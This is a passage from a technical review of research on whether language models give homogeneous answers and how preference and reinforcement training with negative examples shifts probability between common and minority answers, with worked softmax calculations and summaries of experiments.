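Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known claim that language models all give similar answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, describing 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

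For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help. When Jiang and colleagues pooled 25 models' answers to a request and picked the 50 most similar, these came from about eight models on average. In their main example, 1,250 metaphors about time formed two visible groups on a plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

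They also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. Reward models and language-model judges tracked the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training can turn that difference into a strong preference, as expected from the argument about weak KL penalties. However, part of the drop in correlation may be statistical. Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range of human scores, which lowers the correlation even if the reward model's errors are no larger.

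### Feedback on human expression

Homogeneous models could also make people more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research from several fields, describes a feedback loop. Models learn from text in which some languages, cultures and ideologies dominate, and they reproduce the most common patterns. People who use these models to write, study or look for ideas adopt the patterns, which then become more common in human writing.

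Their evidence is mostly about style and does not establish that people's opinions have converged. College essays written by language models resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within groups, and stylistic variation has been declining on Reddit and in scientific writing. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more similar to one another.

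As with SFT, a model that minimized the next-token prediction loss perfectly would match the frequencies in its training data. The narrowing therefore has to come from something other than this loss, such as the data, imperfect learning, sampling settings or post-training. Sourati and colleagues disagree, and also blame next-token prediction itself because it favours likely continuations.

### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

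Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the main results of Jiang and colleagues. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. The answers included 37 different comparisons, and a single answer could contain several. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The answers contained one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

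People who hold this view argue that if models already produce the rare metaphors, a better prompt might bring them out, whereas metaphors that had vanished would require new training. But most of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in lists. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

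Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, and their correction only slightly eases the concern about viewpoints. A model that argues for A 85 percent of the time and occasionally mentions D in a list has not lost D, but it is still far from distributional pluralism if a fifth of the population holds D.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

A second criticism concerns the comparison with unrelated requests. Two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more similar than answers to different requests, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways, using data from the original study:

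| | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model labelled the ideas (15 requests) | 0.70 | 20% |
| An algorithm grouped the embeddings (50 requests) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 is thus weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Still, in the original study, about 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this excess is real. They also reproduced the original study's main statistic, finding an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models.

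The finding that eight models appear in each group of 50 similar answers is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The count would be one if no model's answers resembled another's, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 truly different writers.

The most important missing comparison is with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so human writers might also favour it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected a language model had written most of them. Their stricter baseline comes from language models, so any style that all the models share raises it. The excess similarity could therefore be larger if measured against human answers.

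Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge the conclusion that developers must solve the problem in training. Jiang and colleagues had tested one alternative sampling method and no alternative prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues chose five rewordings of the prompt in advance, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the embeddings more widely. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

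The evidence that prompting produced more ideas is much weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which could be due to chance. Meanwhile, the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20 percent to about 40 percent. Those answers may contain new ideas or may just be obscurely written, and the researchers did not measure quality.

### Comparisons with human answers

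*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* provides a human baseline for other tasks. Yang, Wenger and So took two equal samples of human answers and used one as the reference. They then counted how many of its answers had a close neighbour, by embedding distance, in the other human sample or in a model's sample of the same size. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at a low and a high temperature. The table gives the percentage of reference answers with a close neighbour:

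| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 20.8 | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Words with unrelated meanings | 22.0 | 55.2 | 89.4 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9 | 53.4 | 88.5 |

Nearly all the models' answers were close to something a person had written, but they clustered around the most typical human answers, and the gap in coverage between models and people was largest for unusual ones. Pooling the outputs of several models increased coverage only slightly, and the pool still covered less than one human sample did. The fan fiction that the models missed was more likely to have characters from outside the Harry Potter books or fragmentary prose.

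This is a serious problem for the view that similarity only reflects a shared request, because people answered the same request too. The large effect of temperature suggests that sampling settings cause some of the shortfall in variety. But the models are small by current standards and the tasks concern ideas and stories, so the study doesn't show whether models also miss unusual opinions.

### Many positions in one response

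Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that an assistant's answers resemble one another because, after post-training, each longer response combines points that a base model spreads over many answers. Distributional pluralism then falls, while Overton pluralism can rise.

The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B answered 434 short questions about controversial topics. Answers averaged 37 words from the base model and 412 from the chat model, and the vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides far more often and more consistently.

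In a second test, Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions, many of them from online forums. For each response from the chat model, they drew five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer already covered. Base answers with content that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training had removed little useful information. This fits the finding that part of Olmo 3's lost diversity consisted of errors.

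The test could easily have missed rare views. An answer that the base model gives 5 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of appearing at least once in five samples. GPT-4 may also have rated some answers as unhelpful because they were unfamiliar. And "both" is not always an improvement, since one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model with three example questions and answers, without changing its parameters. Its answers on the controversial questions grew to 203 words, their overlap rose to 0.23, and their stances became more consistent. Some of the uniformity therefore comes from answering like an assistant, and can arise without training against negatives. The chat model was even more uniform, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of its training was responsible.

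Even if Lake and colleagues are right, negatives could contribute to the shift. Suppose a rater compares an answer that argues only for D with an overview of all four positions, and prefers the overview. Preference training makes the model less likely to argue only for D, but the overview still includes a paragraph on D. A reader still learns that the position exists, though perhaps not why its supporters find it convincing.

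The same account might explain why the Olmo 3 Instruct model's answers on contested topics became more similar. Answers would be similar whether the model always gave the same overview or always took the same side, and only counting the positions within each response could distinguish the two.

### How many viewpoints a response covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, made such a count with 1,209 people in the United States. Each participant received three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of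 5 ("mostly represented").

On average, the models covered 35 to 41 percent of the viewpoints. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raised the average across models from 39 to 48 percent, so the models tended to leave out less popular views. For example, participants held six viewpoints on a question about gun control, and about 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws. A response that represented only the majority view and a mixed position held by 5 percent would score 33 percent unweighted but about 66 percent weighted.

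Coverage rises to 69 percent if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represents it. The models differed considerably in the viewpoints they covered, which counts against a single hivemind, but nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from all eight.

These results count against the idea that a long, balanced response usually makes up for the loss of varied ones. But they don't refute Lake and colleagues, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, and a base model might have scored even lower. The rating is also a stricter test than whether a response mentions a view. A supporter of D who reads one accurate paragraph on D alongside three on other positions may well choose 3 out of 5.

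A neutral tone also does not guarantee that a model covers many viewpoints. Of the eight models, OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions, although people in an earlier study had ranked it the second most politically slanted of the models tested there.

A model that covers many viewpoints can also cover fewer once it learns what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) broke the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. Users who have already taken a position may therefore be the least likely to see other views. In the published review exchange, one reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether a view is present, not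 how many people hold it.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured both by comparing models' book reviews with reviews people had posted on Goodreads by 2017. They grouped the sentences of the human reviews into recurring points about each book. With a plain prompt, the models' reviews contained 41 to 73 percent of these points. When the prompt gave each review a different fictional author, Gemini 2.5 reached 98 percent, but rare points remained underrepresented.

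Majer and colleagues then sorted whole reviews into five types by the points they combined. The human reviews of a book covered 4.9 of the five types on average, and Gemini's covered 1.6, even with the fictional authors. So a model can mention almost every point that people make and still combine them in only a few ways. However, the types depend on how often each point occurs in a review, so they may partly reflect review length. The coverage score also counts points across many reviews rather than within one response, so it does not measure Overton pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it.

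A model can raise its coverage score by listing more views, including some that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report validity alongside coverage. They also say that any list of reasonable views depends on who proposed the views and who judged them, and suggest separate lists for different groups. A response that covers every view most Americans consider reasonable may omit one that a smaller community considers obvious.

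### Which differences matter for which task

Whether similar answers are a problem also depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight categories and specifies what counts as a meaningful difference in each. Answers to a mathematics problem should differ in method but not in result, stories should differ in plot or setting, and answers to a request for advice or an opinion should differ in the view they express. An average over all categories mixes harmful similarity with similarity that users want.

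In a test of this approach, 11 people judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Language models given the definition for the relevant category agreed closely with the majority, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the classifier that comes with NoveltyBench, the test on which ReDiPO showed its gains.

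For advice and opinions alone, the correlation was 0.79 for embedding distance and 0.51 for the NoveltyBench classifier. This is a reason not to dismiss embedding results altogether, since a large drop in distance on contested questions probably reflects some loss of different content. But the category had only 15 pairs, and it includes requests such as ideas for a Mother's Day gift, where answers may suggest different presents without expressing different viewpoints.

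Jain and colleagues also put their definitions into prompts. For the metaphor about time, asking for different creative elements made the answers cover 1.6 to 3.5 times as much area on a plot of their embeddings, depending on the model. They argue that the supposed conflict between quality and diversity may come from measuring both in the same way for every task. That explanation is plausible for prompting, but it does not account for the ungrammatical replies and compliance with harmful requests that followed some of the strong training penalties.

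Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, also holds that diversity has meaning only in a context, but he concludes that a general score can miss the differences that matter to the people a model affects. He wants those people to decide which differences count. When he asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse a man, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. A set of stories with no male nurses could still score well on embedding distance if the plots, settings and wording varied widely.

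## Where the probability goes when an answer is pushed down

Better measures would show whether viewpoints disappear during training, but not why. According to the first of the four views, penalizing a model's own answers removes rare answers, and according to the second, it frees probability for them. The two views differ on where a penalized answer's lost probability goes. For a single training update, this can be calculated exactly, and it depends mainly on how common the penalized answer was.

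### One update in the four-answer example

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose for now that A, B, C and D are single tokens. To penalize an answer y, the trainer changes the logits in the direction that lowers log p_y fastest. Since log p_y equals z_y minus the logarithm of the sum, its derivative is 1 − p_y with respect to y's own logit and −p_i with respect to any other. An update with step size η therefore makes these changes:

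$$z_y\to z_y-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad z_i\to z_i+\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for } i\neq y$$

The penalized answer's logit falls by the step size times 1 − p_y, where p_y is that answer's probability, and each other answer's logit rises by the step size times its own probability. Among these other answers, the logits of common ones rise more than those of rare ones, so the common answers become even more probable relative to the rare ones. Their proportions would stay the same only if all their logits rose by the same amount.

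With a step of 1, penalizing A lowers its logit by 0.4 and raises the others by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The shares become about 45, 36, 12 and 6 percent. Penalizing D lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises A's by 0.6, which gives about 71, 21, 7 and 1 percent. These are the results for each possible penalty, in percent:

| Penalized answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
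| A | 45.4 | 36.2 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| B | 79.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 72.5 | 21.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| D | 70.8 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |

D gains probability only when A is penalized. When B or C is penalized, A gains more probability than the penalized answer loses, and D's probability falls even though the update did not target it. Entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.15 when A is penalized and falls to 0.81 when D is penalized.

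### When a minority answer gains

For a small step, the change in an unpenalized answer's log-probability is its own logit's rise minus the average change across all logits, weighted by probability. This works out to

$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\eta\Big(p_i+p_y-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent samples agree, which is 43.5 percent in the example. A minority answer gains probability if its own probability plus the penalized answer's is more than this sum, and loses probability if the total is less. Penalizing the most common answer always raises the probabilities of the others, because the sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability.

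The threshold rises as a model becomes more concentrated. If all four answers had a share of 25 percent, penalizing any one would raise the other three. If A had 95 percent, the threshold would be about 90 percent, and only a penalty on A would raise D's share. Penalties therefore pose the greatest risk to rare answers in a model that has already lost much of its diversity.

Even a penalty on A raises D's share only while A is common. If the trainer penalizes A four times in a row, D's share rises from 5 percent to 5.9 and then 6.4, but falls to 5.4 and then 3.4. By then A has 2 percent and B has 85. Each step raises B's logit more than C's or D's, and from the third step on, A is too rare for the penalty to increase D's share. A trainer who penalizes common answers therefore has to keep checking which answers are common.

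Penalizing A once also multiplies the probability of every very rare answer, including nonsensical ones, by about 1.13. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a very large number of possible nonsensical continuations.

### Penalizing every fresh sample alike

Suppose the trainer samples answers from the current model and penalizes all of them equally. A then receives most of the penalties, so one might expect its share to fall. But the average change in each logit is proportional to

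$$\sum_y p_y\big(\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i\big)=p_i-p_i=0$$

where the bracketed 1 equals one if i is the penalized answer and zero otherwise. A is penalized often, but each penalty lowers its logit only a little, and the penalties on other answers raise it again. D seldom appears, but falls steeply when it does. To first order in the step size, the two effects cancel for every answer.

In the example, the average of the four outcomes, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is about 58, 27, 10 and 5 percent. The small remaining shift comes from the large step. With a step of 0.1, A's average share is 59.98 percent. Individual updates still move the shares, but in no common direction.

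Penalizing a model's own answers indiscriminately makes minority answers neither more nor less likely. The effect depends on which answers the trainer penalizes and which target answers it pairs them with. For instance, at the start of a SPIN round, the model and its frozen copy are identical and all pairs have equal weight, so the penalties on the model's own answers cancel on average, and the first update is equivalent to a step of SFT on the target answers.

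The cancellation ends once the samples are stale, which happens as soon as the model in training moves away from the frozen copy p_t. If the pairs still have equal weight, the average change that the negatives make to answer i's logit is

$$-\eta\,\big(p_t(i)-p_\theta(i)\big)$$

Stale negatives amplify whatever change the targets began. They lower D further if it has fallen from 5 percent to 3, and raise it further if it has risen to 8 percent. This helps explain why SPIN can overshoot the dataset's proportions and why it keeps pushing down answers that the dataset lacks.

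Unequal weights also make the penalties shift the logits on average. If answer i has weight w_i and the average weight is w̄, the average change in its logit is −η p_i(w_i − w̄), so an answer's logit falls on average only if its weight is above w̄. A frequency penalty that gives A a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 lowers A's logit and raises the rest. In reinforcement learning, the weight is the negative of the reward. DPO and SPIN also weight their pairs unequally once training is under way.

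Answers in a real model also share parameters, so a penalty on one text directly changes the logits of similar texts. The average for fresh, equally weighted samples is still zero, because the gradient with respect to the parameters also averages to zero. But the simple rule for a single penalty no longer holds, since an answer that resembles the penalized one can lose probability too.

### Pairs of answers to one prompt

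In DPO, every negative comes with a chosen answer. When both are single tokens after the same prompt, the terms containing p_i cancel. The chosen answer's logit rises by the step, the rejected answer's falls by the step, and the other logits stay where they are. With a step of 1, the shares become, in percent:

| Chosen | Rejected | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | 31 | 35 | 14 | 19 |
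| B | A | 21 | 65 | 10 | 5 |
| A | B | 87 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A | D | 82 | 13 | 5 | 1 |

Training the model to prefer D to A nearly quadruples D's share, while training it to prefer A to D cuts that share by four fifths. D's share can also fall when the comparison doesn't include D. Training the model to prefer B to A barely reduces it, but training the model to prefer A to B nearly halves it, because A was already so common.

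For longer texts, the cancellation stops where the two answers diverge. If one continues "The city should" with "expand" and the other with "keep", the model predicts all later tokens in different contexts. Nothing then offsets the push on the rejected answer, so the single-penalty rule applies at each of those positions.

### The squeezing effect in trained models

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proved the general pattern and named it the squeezing effect. A negative gradient always lowers the probability of the penalized answer and raises that of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the distribution is concentrated or the penalized answer was already unlikely.

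A classifier that chose among 50 classes illustrates this. When all the classes were about equally likely, a penalty on one spread its probability evenly over the rest. When a few classes dominated, a penalty on the most likely one moved its probability to the other likely classes and left the unlikely ones almost unchanged. But when the penalty fell on a class with a probability of about one in 100,000, the top class gained a great deal and every other class lost, including three that had been fairly likely. The penalized class had almost no probability to lose, so the top class's gain came almost entirely from the other classes.

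In their main experiments, Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from existing datasets, so the rejected answers were off-policy. For 500 prompts, they tracked the probability of up to 14 kinds of answer, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and shuffled words. Nearly all of them eventually became less likely, even the chosen answers.

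DPO moved the missing probability to tokens that the model already favoured. To measure this, the model was fed each chosen answer token by token, and the probability of its most likely next token was recorded at each step. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, whereas that of the chosen answers themselves had risen only from −130 to −90 during SFT. The favoured tokens need not form a good answer and can lead to repeated phrases. More SFT before DPO strengthened the effect because it made the model's predictions more concentrated and the rejected answers less likely.

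As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland included the rejected answers in SFT to make those answers more likely when DPO began to penalize them. The probabilities of the other answers then fell more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, judges slightly preferred the ordinary model's answers to the modified model's. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the modified model's answers in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60 percent.

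These experiments show that unrelated answers can lose probability during preference training. They don't show that minority viewpoints disappear, because the tracked answers were mostly paraphrases and controls. They also provide little direct evidence about self-generated (on-policy) negatives, because Ren and Sutherland did not track answers during on-policy training. Ren and Sutherland expect these negatives to do less harm, because a model usually samples answers to which it assigns high probability, and they present SPIN as an example. They suspect that on-policy sampling also helps for other reasons.

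The four-answer example only partly supports them. A penalty helps very rare answers when the penalized answer's probability is above the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. The probability of a fresh sample equals that sum on average. Penalizing the model's own samples therefore has no average effect on a very rare answer like D, which is still better than the effect of the usual off-policy negative. Occasionally the sample is D itself, and the penalty then moves probability to A.

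Their explanation of why the self-play method SPPO is stable, that its loss contains no negative gradient, appears to be wrong. SPPO does push losing answers down, because the part of its loss for a losing answer is smallest when that answer is less likely than under the reference model. Unlike DPO, SPPO stops pushing at a fixed target.

### Penalizing only wrong answers

If negatives always moved probability to the top answer, training only on negatives should destroy diversity. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Their models wrote eight solutions to each problem, and software checked the final answers. One version of the training only rewarded correct solutions, and another, called negative sample reinforcement, only penalized wrong ones.

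The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on the first attempt and within 256 attempts. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder contest.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Only rewarding correct solutions | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
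| Only penalizing wrong solutions | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, rewards at one tenth strength | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone produced most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy and preserved the model's success over many attempts. It also kept entropy close to its original level, while training with rewards alone made entropy drop quickly. The result on MATH is more reliable than the one on AIME 2025, where the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is only two of 30 problems.

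This is good evidence that self-generated negatives need not narrow a model's output, but weaker evidence about minority answers. A problem counts as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, so a model with four valid methods could lose three of them and keep the same score. Entropy can also stay high while one valid answer replaces another.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by deriving how a penalty changes the logits. They argue that it preserves diversity because the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. But that proportional rise widens the gap between common and rare answers. Suppose a model gives the valid answers A, B, C and D 48, 20, 8 and 4 percent of the time and a wrong answer the other 20 percent. Penalizing the wrong answer with a step of 1 cuts it to 7 percent, but raises A to 63 percent and lowers D to 3.4 percent. If the wrong answer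 had started at 60 percent and D at 2 percent, D would have risen to 2.3 percent, but its share of the valid answers would still have fallen from 5 percent to 4.3 percent.

(Their derivation also multiplies every change by the penalized token's probability, because it differentiates the probability rather than its logarithm. This would make penalties on unlikely tokens very mild. The loss they used in training divides by the probability at the time of sampling, which cancels the extra factor in the first update.)

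The zero-average result makes the difference between rewards and penalties harder to explain. Scores of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones differ from scores of 0 and −1 only by a constant, and adding a constant to every score has no average effect when the samples are fresh. The two kinds of training should therefore have the same average effect over one small update.

The difference presumably comes from what this average leaves out. Each batch of solutions was used for several updates, so the samples became slightly out of date. Chance also affects the two methods differently once a model solves most problems. If all eight sampled solutions are correct, negative training leaves the model unchanged because there is nothing to penalize. Training on rewards alone still makes those eight more likely, which makes correct solutions that were not sampled less likely. A solution with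 a frequency of 5 percent would be absent from about two thirds of such groups. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that negative training stops by itself once a model avoids its mistakes, but no experiment separates these causes.

### Models on which negatives alone fail

Zhu and colleagues tested only two Qwen models. They report that performance declined when they continued training on negative examples alone for hundreds of updates. Adding weak rewards prevented the decline.

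Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that the earlier result was "limited to certain models". On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on negative samples alone gave about the same success rate within 32 attempts as DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both positive and negative samples. On a version of Qwen trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, training on either kind alone damaged the model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on negative samples alone brought no steady improvement, and the model ended up producing garbled text.

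Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that keep moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. This fits the observation that penalizing a common answer raises the probability of nonsense as much as that of rare insight. Entropy and novelty are therefore poor signs of success. Training on negatives alone produced the largest share of word sequences that the model had not written before, but a new sequence may be a new line of reasoning or gibberish.

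In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues tested the central prediction of the softmax calculation by varying the penalty on particular tokens in wrong solutions. A stronger penalty on the most probable fifth of the tokens raised entropy, while a stronger penalty on the least probable fifth lowered entropy. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on how probable the penalized output is, in real models as well as in the four-answer example.

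A3PO is a training method based on this finding. Early in training, it gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong solutions and unlikely tokens in correct ones, then gradually removes the extra weight. Average scores on five reasoning benchmarks were 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than with DAPO.

### A test on open-ended questions

Questions about values have no answer key, so the closest available test is on medical advice. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on Chinese patients' questions, sampling four answers to each. They gave each answer a combined score for format, overlap with and relevance to a doctor's reference answer, and reasoning quality as judged by another language model. Answers that scored below the average for their question served as negatives.

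As in mathematics, training on positives alone made entropy fall quickly, and training on negatives alone kept it high. But here, training on negatives alone sometimes kept raising entropy until the training became unstable. On one of the two datasets, a judge model scored the answers 0.54 out of 1 after training on negatives alone, 0.65 after GRPO and 0.78 after training on positives alone. On the other, the scores were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.74, in the same order.

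Zeng and colleagues report that negatives should count about five times as much as positives. Their figures support this ratio on one dataset, but on the other the best ratio depended on the measure. Their method, EAPO, lowers the weight on positives when entropy drops and raises it when entropy grows. It kept entropy stable, but its average score was only slightly higher than that of training on negatives alone (0.664 compared with 0.662).

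The study interprets better overlap and relevance scores as greater diversity. However, both scores measure how closely an answer matches one doctor's reference reply, so a valid second opinion would lower them. The study shows that negatives can sustain entropy on open-ended questions, but not whether the extra variety contains different medical views.

GRPO can also treat an acceptable answer as a negative. Suppose a model gives four answers to a contested question. Three take position A and score 0.80, and the fourth takes position D and scores 0.79. D is the only answer below the average, so it becomes the only negative. GRPO then divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so the gap of 0.01 pushes D down almost as strongly as a gap of 0.5 would.

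### Penalties that spill over to similar answers

So far, penalizing one answer has affected the others only because probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The effect also spreads through the model's shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Training it to label an image as a 4 also raises the probability it gives to 4 for images of 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. In the same way, penalizing an answer for one input also lowers that answer's probability for similar inputs.

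Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update on a mathematics question changed the likelihood of its correct solutions, resetting the model before each new question. Some correct solutions became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the likelihood of many of these solutions rose several times as much.

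In the worst cases, the wrong solutions were nearly right. One question asked for the number of odd primes below 30. The model listed the primes correctly but left out 29 when it compared the two lists, and answered 8 instead of 9. The penalty applied to every token in that solution, including the correct steps it shared with the right solutions. In another case, the solution was correct but in the wrong format, so the checker rejected it and the update penalized sound reasoning.

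Deng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the damage grows with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the right and wrong solutions. Their remedy reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong solutions that most resemble correct ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 41.1 percent with GRPO, 39.8 percent with no penalties and 41.9 percent with the selective penalty. Penalizing wrong solutions therefore helped overall, even though some of the penalties fell on the wrong tokens. The differences are small, and all the benchmarks were in mathematics.

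This kind of spillover could remove a viewpoint that no rater objects to. Suppose a rater rejects an answer arguing for D because it cites an invented statistic. The penalty applies to the whole answer, so it also lowers the probability of the sentences arguing for D. If most of the model's answers for D contain such errors, D could become rarer even though every rejection was justified.

Style may matter more than position in how far a penalty spreads. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on one text written by ChatGPT, it also assigned higher probability to other ChatGPT texts, even ones with very different meanings. A penalty on one answer in an unusual style might therefore reach other answers in that style, whatever position they take. This remains a prediction, because their experiment used positive examples and small models.

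### Weaker penalties on unlikely answers

If the greatest damage comes from pushing down answers that are already unlikely, the trainer can ease off when a rejected answer becomes unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In their experiments α is 50 and τ is 0.10. When s is well above 0.10, g is close to 1 and the training is ordinary DPO. When s is close to zero, g is below 0.01 and the penalty almost disappears.

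If each answer is a single token, g is 1 for A and 0.08 for D. Ignoring the effect of the chosen answer, a penalty on D with a step of 1 then lowers D's share from 5 percent to 4.5 percent instead of 1.3 percent. A rater who dislikes D therefore reduces its probability much less, while A can still lose probability at the full rate.

The table gives average changes in log-probability for Pythia 410M, relative to the model before DPO. The margin is the change for the chosen answers minus the change for the rejected ones.

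| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on chosen and rejected answers, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | between −1.4 and −3.9 |

Under ordinary DPO, unrelated answers lost even more probability than the chosen ones. The gate prevented most of this but also made the margin smaller. Ren and Sutherland's remedy of including rejected answers in SFT reduced the loss of probability for unrelated answers but not for the chosen ones. Mouiche and Bahi also tested the gate on a small Qwen model and two 7-billion-parameter models, and found less squeezing there too.

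However, the gate may not detect a minority viewpoint, because it uses the average probability of an answer's tokens. Consider a fluent 200-token answer in which one token commits the model to position D. If that token has a probability of 5 percent and the others average 60 percent, the geometric mean is still about 59 percent. Mouiche and Bahi's other version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, which a single token also hardly changes. Both versions would apply almost the same penalty to this answer as to an equally fluent one for A, even though the model rarely gives D.

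## Whether training favours answers in dialect or with minority values

A single preference pair can sharply raise or lower a minority answer's share, depending on whether that answer is chosen or rejected. A penalty on typical answers therefore helps a minority answer reliably only if the dataset contains that answer as a target or the judge prefers it. Judges often prefer standard English to dialect, though the evidence is less consistent than it first appears. Answers that express minority values seldom reach a judge at all.

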